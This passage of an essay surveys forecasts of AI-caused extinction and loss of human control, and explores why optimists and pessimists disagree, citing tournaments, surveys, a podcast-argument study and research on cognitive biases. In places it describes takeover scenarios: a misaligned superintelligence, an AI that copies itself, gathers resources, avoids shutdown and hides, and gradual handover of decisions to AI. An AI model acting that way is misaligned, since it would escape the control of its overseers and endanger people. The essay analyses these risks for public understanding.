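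The general question has no deadline, so for anyone who expects advanced AI to arrive eventually, the probability conditional on its arrival is only a little higher than their answer. But it covers only disempowerment about as bad as extinction, so people who expect humans to lose control to AI that treats them well could answer 0%.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month event in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

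In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, depending on how fast it progressed. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Assuming slow progress up to 2030, with AI still only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 2%. Assuming rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical work, the median was 10%.

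| Who answered | Outcome | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | None | 0.38% |
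| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |

The forecast in the last row comes closest to assuming superintelligence, but it covers deaths, not loss of control. If progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel also sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast is relevant to whether people at large stay in control.

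In headlines, "catastrophe" can mean much less than this. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In that study, losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

A reader of Hanania's post suggests that some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their low risk estimates would then apply to a world in which governments made that special effort, so using the estimates to argue against restrictions would be circular.

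### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions that would change their minds. The median probability they gave for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

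The two groups read and debated each other's arguments, but neither changed its views much. The journalist Dylan Matthews infers that their disagreement isn't caused by a lack of information or exposure to opposing views, since the project gave them plenty of both.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One candidate was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, on average.

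It is easier to see why such questions do so little with some invented numbers. If people update consistently, their estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

P(today) = P(yes) × P(after yes) + P(no) × P(after no)

A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% might give the evaluators' finding a 10% chance of occurring. She would then raise her estimate to 1% if it occurred and lower it to about 0.02% if it didn't. A concerned expert whose estimate is 20% might give the finding a 50% chance, and would move to 24% if it occurred and 16% if it didn't. If the finding occurs, the sceptic's estimate rises about eightfold, but the gap between the two estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to 23.

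Wording can also cause disagreement. In an online discussion of the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, one reader couldn't tell how hard the test was meant to be. Software can fairly easily start a new copy when someone switches off the old one, but breaking into secure computing centres and running there unnoticed is much harder. Two people who agree on the wording of the question may therefore be picturing different events.

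The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes this as the surprising result. It suggests that many sceptics accept that AI could do enormous harm but expect it to take much longer, which would give people more time to respond. But the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes than the question about this century, so the two can't be compared directly.

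Doubt that superintelligence will arrive can't explain most of the sceptics' low estimate of the risk this century, 0.12%. A sceptic who thought superintelligence would carry a 20% risk would have to give it less than a 1% chance of existing by 2100 to reach that estimate. Most sceptics probably also think that people would cope with superintelligence, or at least that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe quickly.

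A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests a deeper difference, which is that some researchers doubt abstract argument can support a strong conclusion without directly relevant data. Such a researcher could find no flaw in the argument that humans would lose control and still barely change their mind, because in their experience clever arguments about new things usually contain a flaw that nobody has found yet.

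The organisers chose the twenty-two people because they disagreed, so the group can't represent everyone. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a larger group, using what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. They had language models break each guest's case into premises, then sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values.

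On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing conclusions from different speakers gave 9,182 pairs, of which 7,526 contradicted each other. They then used the models to identify the root disagreements in each pair, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. They compared these with the disagreements they would expect if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

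| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun expects people to manage the risks through gradual development, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover if a bad one failed.

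Koçak and colleagues trace the wider debate to whether AI is designed by its makers or develops abilities and failures they can't foresee. The most common pessimistic story is of a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that have no place for people. A leading optimistic reply is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, but this doesn't address what would happen if somebody built it. Others do address that, arguing that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it and evolution doesn't.

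The study covers only one host's guests, and its thousands of pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions. Two people checked 200 extracted arguments and found no invented content, but language models also decided what counted as a root disagreement. Speakers may also leave their values unsaid, although the models tried to fill in missing premises. The Institute's participants had weeks to raise conflicts of value, but they too disagreed mainly about how the world works and what will happen.

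### When it sounds like fiction

Some people follow the argument that humans would lose control, find nothing wrong with it, and still don't believe it. They may just find the outcome hard to picture, which can make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, others about vague ones such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine the vague symptoms rated themselves less likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them.

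Deepfakes are much easier to imagine than losing control of the world to a machine, because people have seen deepfakes and know machine takeovers mostly from films. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also describes another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. A person can, without contradiction, give a disaster a 10% chance and worry more about something that is already happening.

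People also have little practice with very small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of AI-caused extinction as a percentage, the typical estimate was a few percent. When they asked for odds, next to examples of rare events, the typical estimate was less than one in a million. These can't both be what people think, and quite possibly neither is. A gut feeling that the risk is "basically zero" may therefore correspond to almost any small number.

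Past warnings that did not come true make the forecast easier to dismiss. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses Western arms deliveries to Ukraine to show how much such false alarms should count. Suppose you give equal odds to two theories, one that each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike and one that it has no chance. After three deliveries without a strike, your belief in the 2% theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

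The same reasoning applies to new AI models. If we start out 50% confident in a theory that each generation has a 2% chance of causing disaster, ten safe generations should lower our confidence to about 45%. If the theory were instead that each generation has a 50% chance, three safe generations should lower it to about 11%. Failed alarms should therefore count heavily against people who confidently predicted disaster, but hardly at all against those who said it was unlikely each time.

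Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, discusses how people can accept an argument without feeling its force. He had noticed that around releases such as GPT-4, people who hadn't been worried about AI became much more worried. This makes sense if the new model surprised them or if they learned something else, such as that experts were quitting their jobs over it, but less sense if they had expected such progress. Carlsmith advises asking how worried you will be when you can see advanced machine intelligence up close, and being that worried now.

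To apply the formula above, suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that within ten years they will work beside an AI that is better than them at everything they do. They expect to put the danger at 20% if that happens and at 2% if it doesn't. Their estimate today should be 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2%, or 14.6%. If they say 3%, they are either ignoring what they expect to learn or expecting to overreact to it.

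They might well be expecting to overreact, since a machine that talks like a person could frighten someone without giving them any new evidence. By the same rule, a pessimist who expects to relax after ten years of friendly AI colleagues should already be a little calmer.

Seeing impressive AI up close may also change when people expect superintelligence, which is a separate question from whether humans would stay in control of it. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a form of oversight, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Someone could come to agree with him just by expecting superintelligence sooner, without becoming more pessimistic about what happens once it exists.

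### When believing it would be expensive

People may also resist the forecast because of what it seems to require of them. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave American Republicans a scientific forecast of global warming along with a proposed remedy, which had no bearing on whether the forecast was right. When the remedy was tighter regulation, 22% accepted the forecast, compared with 55% when the remedy relied on the free market.

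Someone who accepts that superintelligence would probably end human control may feel obliged to give up a career in AI research, a fortune invested in AI, or the hope that AI will cure their illness in time. People with so much to lose have a reason to look hard for flaws in the argument, and they may find real ones.

People who believe the danger is real don't all make the same sacrifice, however. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies discuss the danger. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed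 real government oversight. People who see that they could either stay or leave may find it easier to consider the forecast fairly.

Most members of the public have much less to lose by accepting the forecast, and many say they already do. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares this with the finding that 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and asks what role the belief plays if people hold it and carry on as before.

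People who worry about superintelligence aren't necessarily being inconsistent when they keep using chatbots, because one person stopping has almost no effect on whether anyone builds it. Voting or signing a petition would be a better test of their concern, though even these take effort and seldom change the result. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer to give a pollster, and it could mean 10% or 60%.

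Researchers' beliefs about AI are only loosely connected to the policies they favour, as their views on speed show. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than at present, and 34% if it developed more slowly. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Opinion may have changed after the events of 2026, but the surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't establish by how much.

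How much people would give up to avoid an outcome also depends on how bad they think it is. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to everybody was a bigger loss than the step from peace to 80%. When the researchers described a very long and good future for the survivors, about three quarters did. Many people may therefore believe in a risk of extinction but treat it as one more large disaster.

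### When people refuse the future it describes

A person can also accept the forecast but object to the future it describes. Dean Ball of OpenAI does this in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The title refers to his impression that many people who work on AI believe, but seldom say aloud, that humans will inevitably give up their leading place in the world, or at least that nobody can describe a plausible alternative.

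In Ball's account, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition pushes people to delegate even if nobody wants the result. He accepts that no single group controls the world even now, but says humans collectively have primacy over its affairs because no other species seriously competes with them.

He then rejects it. He argues that people have a claim to run their own civilisation because they built it, and that no citizen has ever lost the right to choose their own path by being less clever than somebody else. His argument doesn't rely on the idea that AI is a mere tool without real understanding, which he calls complacent.

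This argument is about what people are entitled to, and it gives no reason to think they will get it. Ball admits he finds it difficult to describe how humans would stay in control alongside vastly superhuman machines. So he could expect everything a pessimist expects and differ only in refusing to treat it as settled.

Refusal can matter because this forecast, unlike one about an asteroid, is partly about what people will do. Suppose each company will keep people in charge if it expects at least 60% of its rivals to do the same, and will otherwise hand its decisions to AI. If companies all expect 50%, they all hand over their decisions, and if they all expect 70%, none does. Believing that handover is inevitable can therefore help cause it, and a credible public refusal can help prevent it. Such a refusal works only against loss of control through delegation, and only while companies can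 still take decisions back. If the danger is a system that seizes power, people have to refuse before anyone builds it.

People who decide not to accept a future in which humans lose control can also start to predict, without anyone noticing, that it won't happen. They then have less reason to do the work that might make that prediction true.

### The same test for pessimists

Pessimists have psychological reasons for their views as well. People who worry about AI seek out others who worry, and then mostly hear from each other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event, which adapted a question from the 2023 researcher survey. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate of existential risk from AI was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The organisers had added a phrase about AI development continuing unimpeded,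 and more than two years had passed since the researcher survey, but they think the difference probably also reflects who chose to come.

Palisade admits to the same problem with its interviews, in one of which Geoffrey Irving, another inventor of debate, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. If nearly everyone who agreed was already worried, a viewer who hears twelve worried people learns very little about what their colleagues think.

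Dramatic stories can also make a disaster seem too likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although adding the invasion could only make the event less likely. The same effect may explain why the researchers asked about disaster through loss of control gave 10%, when others gave 5% to disaster from AI of any kind. A detailed story about an AI that copies itself, hides and then strikes may be vivid, but it is less likely to be true than the bare claim that people lose control. Likewise, a detailed story about an AI that cures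 every disease is less likely to be true than the claim that things go well.

Pessimists can have careers at stake too. Safety researchers have jobs partly because people think AI is dangerous, nonprofits raise money by warning about the danger, and an AI company can make its products sound powerful by calling them a threat. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells Palisade's viewers they should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Someone who has organised their life around preventing a catastrophe might also find it painful to learn there was never much danger.

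In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has built AI systems herself, looks for the source of such warnings in the ideologies of the technology world. That may explain well how some people came to hold their views, but explaining a belief does not refute it. A smoke-alarm salesman has an interest in telling you that your wiring is unsafe, but it may still be unsafe. Likewise, a chief executive's interest in saying that superintelligence will be fine does not make the claim false.

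Motives affect how much weight to give someone's word. If a person would say the same thing whether or not it was true, their saying it is no evidence. But anyone can check their arguments without trusting them. If every pessimist had adopted their view from friends and every optimist held shares in an AI company, their estimates would provide almost no evidence, but it would still be an open question whether training leaves an AI's aims wrong enough to threaten human control.
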